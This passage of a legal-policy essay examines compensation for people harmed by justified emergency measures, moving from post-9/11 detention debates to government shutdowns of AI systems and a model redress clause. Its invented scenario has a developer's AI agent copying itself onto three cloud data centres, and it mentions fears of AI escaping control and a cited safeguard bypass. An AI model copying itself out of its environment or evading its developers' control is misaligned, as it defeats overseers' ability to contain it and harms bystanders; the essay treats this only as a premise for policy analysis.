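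In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), the Supreme Court refused to let men detained after September 11 sue senior officials for damages over the detention policy. The men had left custody long before, which suggests that judges have reasons to refuse besides the fear of freeing a terrorist. But the men were suing officials personally, and the judges might have been more willing to award damages from the treasury. Even so, Kontorovich's plan would probably need a statute telling judges to award the money. A statute would not help people who give up their claims to get out of custody. Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen whom the military held without charge, agreed not to sue as a condition of his release in 2004.

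### Whether payment legitimises detention

David Cole, a Georgetown University law professor who represented some of the September 11 detainees, replied to Ackerman in the same journal with *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004). He thought payment would make it easier for officials to lock up people they had no reason to suspect. He imagined them admitting that they had held an innocent person without evidence and adding, "but we paid you for it".

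He also doubted that mass detention works. After bombs exploded in eight American cities in 1919, the government rounded up several thousand foreigners in the Palmer Raids and found that none had been involved. It caught no spies or saboteurs through the wartime camps. In a 2006 New York Review of Books article on Ackerman's book, Cole reported that none of the 5,000 people detained after September 11 stood convicted of a terrorist offence.

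Cole thought the payments were incoherent too. If the law permits a detention, he argued, nobody has done anything wrong and there is nothing to compensate. He would make payment depend on whether the police had good grounds at the time. Under Ackerman's original plan, a man detained on strong evidence would get the full amount if he turned out to be innocent, while a man detained for no reason might get nothing if police later discovered that he had committed credit card fraud. This would encourage prosecutors to look for petty offences. Cole mentioned James Yee, a Muslim army chaplain at Guantánamo Bay. The military accused Yee of espionage and, as that case collapsed, charged him with adultery and possessing pornography, but eventually dropped everything.

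Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, accepted the point about petty offences and said only people convicted of terrorism should have to return their compensation. He answered the moral objection by imagining a new virus escaping from a government laboratory in New Mexico. No test can detect the virus for sixty days, and one infected person could start an epidemic. Each of the laboratory's neighbours is probably healthy, but most people would accept a sixty-day quarantine if the authorities treated the neighbours well and covered their losses. Ackerman thought detaining people with a small chance of being terrorists was morally the same, if it greatly reduced the risk of another attack.

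The story shows that someone can support paying people for their confinement and still think the state was right to confine them, so Cole's charge of incoherence fails. The neighbours have lost two months for everybody else's benefit, which puts them in the same position as someone who suffers a justified wrong. But being held as a possible terrorist carries a stigma that living near a laboratory does not, and the police may have picked the detainee for his religion. O'Leary recalls that many people at first blamed Muslim extremists for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which an American militant had carried out. She writes that if the president had rounded up Muslims, money would not have begun to repair the damage.

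Cole was right that a person held without grounds deserves more than one held on reasonable evidence. In the book, Ackerman required "reasonable suspicion", the standard that allows American police to stop somebody briefly in the street. But no judge could have enforced it during the 45 days, and the daily payment would have been the same whether or not the police had met it. A better law would pay the flat rate to everyone who turned out to be innocent, add damages for anyone the police had no grounds to detain, and, like South Africa's constitution, let a judge release people early.

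The worry about legitimacy is most serious when a legislature grants a new power to detain in return for the payments, as Ackerman proposed. In Trinidad, ministers already have that power and pay nothing unless someone breaks the rules. A law that only added the payments would not authorise any detention that is now illegal, though it might make ministers more comfortable using their powers.

### Buying permission to do wrong

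A price can also change how people think about an act. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, lateness rose, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A minister might come to see $500 as the fee for a day's detention. The law professor James Boyd White had made a related objection to relying on damages for illegal searches, which he called "a kind of forced exchange".

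Kontorovich answers that the real alternative in an emergency is detention without compensation. The day-care fine replaced a sense of obligation that had kept most parents punctual. If he is right that courts won't stop mass detentions in an emergency, the prohibition on them doesn't restrain the government in the same way, and a price of $500 is at least more of a restraint than no price. This answer works only for detentions that judges would have allowed anyway. A payment law should therefore say that paying does not make a detention lawful and that a court may still end it.

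Neither plan includes an apology, although under Kontorovich's a judge would at least state that the government had violated the detainee's rights.

### Whether the government feels the cost

A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes makes less profit, so it has a reason to cause less harm. In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that governments do not respond this way, because politicians care about votes and taxpayers bear the cost of compensation. After a terrorist attack, a president may gain more support from 5,000 arrests than he loses by spending $112.5 million of public money on compensation.

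Ackerman anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that agencies might expect Congress to cover their costs, but thought it would be "a brave agency" that counted on getting all the money back. He argued that even a partial loss might affect decisions in doubtful cases. He offered no evidence for this, and the largest security agencies might hardly notice such a loss.

Small American towns provide some evidence that public bodies respond to such costs. Many buy insurance against claims over police misconduct, and in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), John Rappaport describes how insurers press police forces to change their training and rules. Maywood, California, disbanded its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance. A national government can absorb such costs much more easily, because it can raise taxes or borrow.

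Making an agency pay also creates a risk for detainees, who may have to wait if it runs out of money. In the United States, a permanent fund called the Judgment Fund pays most court awards against the federal government without a new vote in Congress. Under a 2002 law, agencies that lose discrimination cases must repay the fund from their own budgets. A detention law could copy this arrangement by requiring the treasury to pay the detainee within ninety days and then recover the money from the agency, so that a dispute between the two would not delay the payment.

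### What existing law already promises

Under some existing law, a state may owe money for something it was entitled to do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on states' responsibility for breaking international law. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Article 27 adds that a successful plea does not settle "the question of compensation for any material loss".

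The wording of Article 27 leaves open whether the state must pay, and arbitrators have disagreed. Argentina pleaded necessity when American investors in its gas industry challenged emergency measures it had taken during its economic collapse. In 2005 the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* rejected the plea and said that even a valid one would not have removed the duty to compensate. A year later, the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* accepted the plea for a period of about seventeen months and made the investor bear its losses for that time. Article 27 mentions only material loss and mainly concerns what states owe each other. A detainee could not sue under it in an ordinary court.

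Two human rights treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, guarantee compensation to anyone whom a state unlawfully arrests or detains. But the right does not cover lawful detention under a valid derogation, and the treaties do not set an amount. After September 11, Britain held foreign terrorism suspects without trial under an emergency derogation. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that the scheme discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and citizens. It awarded the successful applicants at most €3,900 each, although Britain had held some of them for more than three years. The court kept the awards low because Britain had acted in response to a public emergency.

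German law comes closest to compensating people for justified wrongs. Its doctrine of special sacrifice goes back to a Prussian code of 1794, which required the state to compensate anyone forced to give up individual rights for the common good. Claimants do not have to show that officials broke the law, but they must have borne a burden that others did not. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice applied the doctrine to an injury from compulsory vaccination. In 2017 it held that a man could claim for pain as well as financial loss after police injured his shoulder while handcuffing him. The police had mistaken him for a suspect after a shooting, but had acted lawfully.

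The nineteen innocent people in the building with the bomber would have a good argument under this doctrine, because the police singled them out to protect everyone else. A hotel owner whose business the government closed during the pandemic had a weaker argument. The court rejected such a claim in 2022, partly because so many people had shared the burden. It thought parliament should decide how to distribute help on that scale.

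Germany also sets a fixed daily rate of compensation for some lawful detentions. A person held in custody before trial and then acquitted can usually claim this rate, which parliament raised from €25 to €75 in 2020, plus any financial losses. Someone whose own gross negligence led to the detention may get nothing. The scheme covers ordinary prosecutions, but it shows that a state can routinely compensate people it detained on reasonable suspicion and still detain suspects.

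### Who could undo the promise

Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States, so he proposed an ordinary statute. Cole objected that Congress could repeal it by a simple majority as soon as the next emergency made it inconvenient. Minow (2006) made the same point in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*. Other devices are harder to undo, but none is completely safe.

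| Device | Who could undo it | What undoing it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial scheme | A minister | Some bad publicity |
| Ordinary statute | A simple majority in parliament | A public vote, and perhaps lawsuits over existing claims |
| Constitutional clause | Usually a large majority, sometimes with regional consent | Long negotiations with the opposition |
| Treaty | The government, usually after giving notice | Damaged relations, and loss of the treaty's other benefits |
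| Prepaid fund | Parliament, or trustees who refuse to pay | A visible seizure of money meant for victims |
| Insurance | Either side, by not renewing | Loss of future cover, but not of existing claims |
| Contract | Parliament, in some countries | Damages, and worse terms in later contracts |
| Independent assessor | A government that appoints or funds nobody | Very little, unless claimants can go to court |

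A minister's promise of compensation gives little protection. In April 2006 Britain's home secretary, Charles Clarke, abolished a discretionary scheme for victims of miscarriages of justice with immediate effect, but kept a narrower scheme that had a statutory basis. A statute is less secure where parliament can cancel existing claims, as Britain's did through the War Damage Act 1965, than where judges protect claims as property. Legislators can make compensation more secure by stating that the right to payment arises on the day of detention. A later parliament could then end the scheme for new detainees more easily than it could take money from people who had already qualified.

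A constitutional clause is the hardest of these devices to repeal, but it works badly for details such as amounts. Article 40 of Japan's constitution allows anyone acquitted after arrest or detention to seek redress from the state, but leaves the terms to ordinary law, which sets a maximum of 12,500 yen (about $80) a day. In 2025 a court used the maximum rate to award 217 million yen to Iwao Hakamada, a former boxer acquitted after more than four decades on death row. Parliament could lower the maximum without amending the constitution. A clause could guard against this by linking the rate to average wages, much as Argentina linked its payments to civil-service pay.

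States can leave most treaties. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew from the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, after a year's notice, because the regional human rights bodies were delaying executions. A year's notice still helps detainees, since many emergencies last less than a year and the state remains answerable for what it did before leaving. But redress under a treaty is slow and depends on the state to carry out the judgment.

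With a prepaid fund of $112.5 million already in a trust, nobody would have to find the money during a recession or a war. But the money would sit for years, perhaps decades, and politicians would be tempted to spend it on something else. A full fund also does not guarantee payment, since South Africa, for example, has left reparations money unspent. The trustees therefore need a duty to pay that claimants can sue to enforce.

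If the state bought insurance, a private company would owe the money, and the national parliament would have only limited power over a foreign insurer. However, the government would decide whether to cause the loss, and insurers rarely cover deliberate acts because a customer with cover has less reason to avoid them. They might insure detentions if the state paid the first few million dollars itself and its premium rose after each emergency. Even then, a round-up of 5,000 people could be too unpredictable to price.

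Contracts can protect people against later attempts by the government to cut what it owes them. In 1933 Congress tried to save money by cancelling insurance policies that the government had sold to soldiers during the First World War. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court ruled that the policies were contracts and that the Constitution protected them as property, unlike pensions, which Congress could withdraw because they were gifts. But the Court said that Congress could withdraw the government's consent to be sued, leaving people with a valid contract and no way to enforce it.

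An oil company can negotiate such a contract before a war, but future detainees cannot, because nobody knows who they will be. A state could instead sign one with a trustee who would act for whoever the police later detained. This arrangement is untested, and a court might ask what the trustee had given in return.

An independent assessor can stop ministers from deciding claims against themselves, but Canada's assessor cannot review a claim until a minister has decided it. That gap would close if claimants could treat a claim left undecided for ninety days as refused, and appeal. The assessor would also need a list of detainees. Minow asked how anyone could establish who deserved payment when the government kept its conduct secret, and Cole reported in 2004 that more than 700 of the post-September 11 arrests were still secret. Under Ackerman's plan, prosecutors would have to bring each detainee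 before a judge soon after the arrest and state the reasons for it. The judge could not examine the evidence at that stage, but the hearing would create a record that an assessor could use.

A government may also leave its promise of compensation in place and act under another law. In 2001 Congress gave the attorney general a new power to detain foreign terrorism suspects, with time limits and court review. Cole found that the attorney general had not used it in more than two years, because older immigration and criminal laws let him hold people with fewer restrictions. Ackerman proposed repealing the competing powers, which would be a huge task. Legislators could more easily make the payment depend on what happened to the person. If the state owed $500 a day to anyone it held as a security suspect and then neither charged nor deported, it could not avoid paying by choosing a different statute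 or by never declaring an emergency. It could still avoid paying by deporting the person, so the law would also have to cover deportations for minor breaches of immigration rules.

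## Whether redress for AI emergency measures can be promised in advance

A promise of compensation that covered only declared emergencies would not have applied in June 2026, when the US government restricted two AI models without declaring one. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

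The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was an unnecessary act or a justified wrong. Either way, customers lost access to the models for up to 19 days, and export-control law gives them no obvious claim.

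### What governments could order

Some researchers fear that a future AI system could escape its developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon, and want governments to be able to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed plans. Under its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, states would ban anyone from training a model with more than a trillion trillion computing operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Within 120 days, states would also place under monitoring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

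States would also ban research that makes AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb another country's data centre.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips or subsidise the electricity of owners who cooperate. But the treaty's articles give nobody a right to payment, so if American bombs killed a night guard at a foreign data centre, his family would have no claim under the treaty. States can take disputes to a council, which would also review each attack. The council would initially include only the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

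In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and people who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, mentions no compensation, inquiry or right of appeal. It defines superintelligence partly as matching human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might cover products already on sale.

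The White House accord of September 2026 is much more limited. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact in which AI companies accepted outside evaluators and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu mentions no compensation, and a company that restricts its own model under a voluntary pact would struggle to show that the state owed it any.

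Only one of these AI proposals would let anyone seek compensation in court. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Under the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules, or might be about to, they could close its premises themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could order compensation.

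Oddly, the amendment would give this right to an operator that officials suspected of disobedience, but not to one that switched everything off as soon as the minister asked. It also gives nothing to workers or customers. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026.

The United States could use older laws too. The Center for American Progress (2024) listed the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the powers a president could apply to AI. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close communications networks during a war or threat of war, or authorize the government to use them. The act provides compensation for use but not for closure. If the owner rejects the amount offered, the government pays 75 per cent of it and the owner can sue for more. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials suppress a patent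 application for national security, but the inventor can claim compensation for the damage. American law therefore already provides compensation for some justified secrecy, though a researcher who only wanted to publish a paper could not use this act.

### Who would lose what

Firms would have the largest claims. A halt would cost AI developers revenue, and closing a data centre would also interrupt every unrelated business that rented space in it.

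Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, many of whom would lose their work under a research ban. They cite, as a precedent for helping these workers, a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop construction of new data centres, so builders could also lose work.

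Other people rely on AI services to do their jobs or manage a disability. The number affected by an emergency shutdown would depend on where the dangerous system was running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that a system is fairly straightforward to shut down while it is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Officials might then have to cut off whole networks.

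People whom officials wrongly suspected would have the most in common with the man from Sangre Grande. Under the draft treaty, anyone who carried out unauthorised development above the limits would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Police would run sting operations against chip buyers, and some of those they caught would presumably be ordinary dealers or scientists who had misunderstood a new rule.

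### Why American law often pays nothing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company whose data centre the government closed might sue on this basis, but it would often lose.

In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court awarded the owners nothing, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court made the government pay for the losses that resulted when it seized and ran a coal mine to prevent a strike. By analogy, a government that ordered a developer to stop training would probably owe nothing, but one that took over the developer's chips would have to pay. It would therefore save money by leaving the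 chips idle, even if it could use them to keep a hospital's software running.

Courts are even less willing to require compensation when the property is dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a fungus fatal to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. The usual reasoning is that nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures others, so a state that prevents the injury takes nothing from the owner. The cedar owners had not been careless, and their trees were a danger only because other people's more valuable apple trees grew nearby.

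Bystanders may also go uncompensated. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, which made a customer's valuable contract worthless. The customer got nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A subscriber to an AI service would face the same problem, and an employee who lost a job would usually have no property to claim for. In 2020, Texas police wrecked Vicki Baker's house while pursuing a fugitive who had hidden there. A federal appeals court held that the Fifth Amendment did not entitle her to payment, because the damage was necessary in an emergency. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024, though two justices called the question important and unresolved.

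### Whether the owner is owed less than a bystander

There is a good moral case for paying the owner of a dangerous system less than a bystander. The owner created the risk and expected to profit from it. Investors were warned too, since Basu reports that Anthropic said in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A blind person who uses an app hosted in the same data centre did not help create the danger and could not have prevented it.

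But the first company whose system misbehaves may just be unlucky, and its competitors may have been no more careful. Officials may also be wrong about the danger, as Anthropic said they were in June. So the state should probably pay a careful owner some compensation for equipment it destroys, but not for the profits a dangerous system would have earned.

The US Department of Agriculture treats poultry farmers in much this way. It pays for birds it orders killed in a bird flu outbreak but not for those that have already died, which gives farmers a reason to report the disease early. Since late 2024 it has also required many farms that have had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before it will pay them again.

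### AI systems as claimants

A few writers think AI systems might themselves be owed something. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman propose storing enough information about the most advanced systems that people could later revive them and improve their existence. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because the models might have morally relevant interests.

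Nobody knows whether any current model can be wronged, so a daily payment would make little sense. Keeping a copy of a paused model is cheap, though, and leaves the question open. Keeping a copy of a system that has tried to escape is riskier, because someone might steal it or switch it back on. Sanders and Casar would have the government destroy any superintelligence, which would rule out compensating it later. That would be reasonable if the danger were as great as they fear, even if the system had interests.

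### A model clause

The following draft avoids several failures of earlier schemes.

1. This law applies when a public body, in order to prevent serious harm from an AI system, orders or asks anyone to stop training, running or publishing something, seizes or shuts down equipment, cuts off a network, or searches or detains a person. It applies whichever power the body uses, and whether or not anyone has declared an emergency.
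2. The treasury pays people before firms, wherever they live, at rates tied to the national median daily wage. Someone whom the body detains, and whom no court convicts over the emergency, gets two days' wages for each day. Someone who loses work gets 80 per cent of a day's wage for each working day, for up to 130 days. Someone who relies on a service because of illness or disability gets a tenth of a day's wage for each day without it. The family of anyone killed gets 2,000 days' wages.
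3. A firm that neither built nor ran the dangerous system recovers its proven costs and the market value of equipment that the state keeps or destroys. The system's developer recovers half the value of its equipment if it obeyed the safety rules and reported the danger promptly, and otherwise nothing. If the public body had no reasonable grounds to act, every firm, including the developer, can claim its full losses.
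4. An assessor whom senior judges appoint decides each claim within 90 days. A claimant can treat silence as a refusal and appeal to a court. Accepting a payment settles only the loss it covers.
5. The treasury pays within 30 days, without a new vote in parliament. It then recovers the money from any developer that caused the danger by breaking the safety rules, or else from a levy on all large developers.
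6. A judge opens a public inquiry within 60 days of the first order and reports within a year, even if the danger continues. The judge can compel witnesses and documents.
7. The public body gives the assessor all its evidence within 14 days of acting. Claimants get a summary, and a lawyer with security clearance challenges the rest for them. The evidence becomes public after two years unless a court decides, each year, that publishing it would be dangerous. The body also tells everyone it investigated, on the same timetable.
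8. The public body writes to each person it wrongly suspected, states what it did and confirms that it has nothing against them.

In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI, another developer, to delay a new model, and Perez reports that it complied under protest. The words "or asks" in the first paragraph would cover that request. The deadline for the inquiry runs from the first order because an AI emergency may have no clear end. Scher and colleagues, for example, want their halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades. Canada's deadline runs from the end of the emergency. Under that rule, many victims of a decades-long halt might die before the inquiry began.

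Parliament could still repeal this clause like any other law, unless it used one of the firmer devices, such as a constitutional guarantee.

### An invented emergency

This example is invented. In a country where the median wage is $250 a day, a developer's AI agent copies itself onto machines in three data centres that belong to a cloud company. The government closes all three for 14 days and destroys 1,000 chips that it cannot be sure are clean. It stops 30 researchers from working on a related method for 60 working days. Police hold 40 people for five days on suspicion of helping the agent, and courts later convict two of them. The data centres also ran software for 150 other firms and hosted an app that tells 20,000 blind people what is around them.

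| Claimants | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 38 people whom police detained and courts did not convict | 38 × 5 days × $500 | $95,000 |
| 30 researchers | 30 × 60 days × $200 | $360,000 |
| 600 data-centre workers sent home without pay | 600 × 10 working days × $200 | $1,200,000 |
| 20,000 blind users | 20,000 × 14 days × $25 | $7,000,000 |
| 150 other firms | 150 × $80,000 in proven costs | $12,000,000 |
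| The cloud company | 1,000 chips × $20,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Total | | $40,655,000 |

Each cleared detainee gets $2,500 and a letter. These payments make up less than 0.25 per cent of the total, so even a government in serious financial trouble could afford them.

The developer claims $400 million in lost revenue. The assessor refuses the claim because the developer had ignored two internal warnings that the safety rules required it to report, and the treasury bills the developer for the $40.7 million. If the inquiry had instead found that the agent never left its test environment, and that engineers had proved this to ministers before they gave the order, the government would owe the developer the $400 million. That is nearly ten times the combined amount for everyone in the table.

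### If the emergency measure fails

A promise of redress matters only if people survive, so the possibility that an AI system kills everyone does not count against it. A partial disaster is a harder case, because the banks might be down and the treasury might be unable to borrow, as Lord Radcliffe feared it would be after a lost war. The state could at least keep offline records of whom it had harmed, and pay people in instalments before it paid any firms.

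### Whether the bill would deter ministers

A minister who feared a large compensation bill might wait too long to stop a dangerous AI system. There is already some evidence that such systems run for too long. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them, although in some cases it may not have been possible to stop it.

A $40.7 million bill like the one in the example should not make this much worse. If a shutdown had a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, it would be worth that amount as long as the disaster would do more than about $4.1 billion of damage. The minister would not pay personally. If there had been reasonable grounds for the shutdown at the time, the state would not face the developer's full claim even if the danger was later found not to be real.

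No government could promise to compensate shareholders fully for the losses from a long worldwide halt. Basu reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. A government that tried to cover losses on that scale might never order a halt. This is the main practical reason for excluding a developer's lost profits. Payments to individuals would be much cheaper. Supporting all 5,000 leading technical staff for the maximum 130 days would cost $130 million at the example's rates.

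But paying every user of a popular service would be unaffordable. At $25 a day, paying 100 million users for two weeks would cost $35 billion. The clause therefore pays only those who rely on a service because of illness or disability. This leaves out, for example, a freelance translator who loses two weeks' income but cannot show that anyone ordered her to stop work. An assessor would face many borderline cases like hers.

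### Paying people who made the danger

Some of the researchers receiving wages under the clause would have helped to build the dangerous system. The payments could be worth making even to people with no moral claim to them, because a scientist with a mortgage and no income is more likely to accept an offer from a secret project. Companies, by contrast, could game the rules. If the state bought out dangerous systems at full value, a struggling developer might profit from building one. Paying half the value of the hardware, and only to developers that followed the rules, should be too little to tempt anyone.

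### Secret evidence

The June directive shows how little the public may learn. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which officials review leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

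Secrecy is sometimes justified because a description of how to get around a model's safeguards could help attackers. The assessor would therefore need technical staff who could test such a method in private. Even so, an agency could hide evidence from the assessor or quietly tell employers not to hire someone. The clause requires the agency to tell that person within two years unless a court agrees otherwise, but an agency willing to break the law could ignore that too, and whistleblowers might then be the only way to find out.

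### What the money leaves unpaid

As Hayenhjelm argues, a payment fixed before the harm cannot express regret for it. This hardly matters for most of the sums in the table, because a cloud company needs the price of its chips rather than an expression of regret. It matters much more to the 38 people whom police suspected of helping a dangerous machine to escape. Besides sending the required letter, the minister could visit them, tell them what she knew when she signed the order, and acknowledge that they were harmed to keep other people safe.

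The researchers might care more about credit than about lost wages. If the state suppressed a paper, it could record the date it received the paper and confirm that date publicly once the ban ended. If a rival abroad had published the same result in the meantime, the author could then at least prove who had it first.
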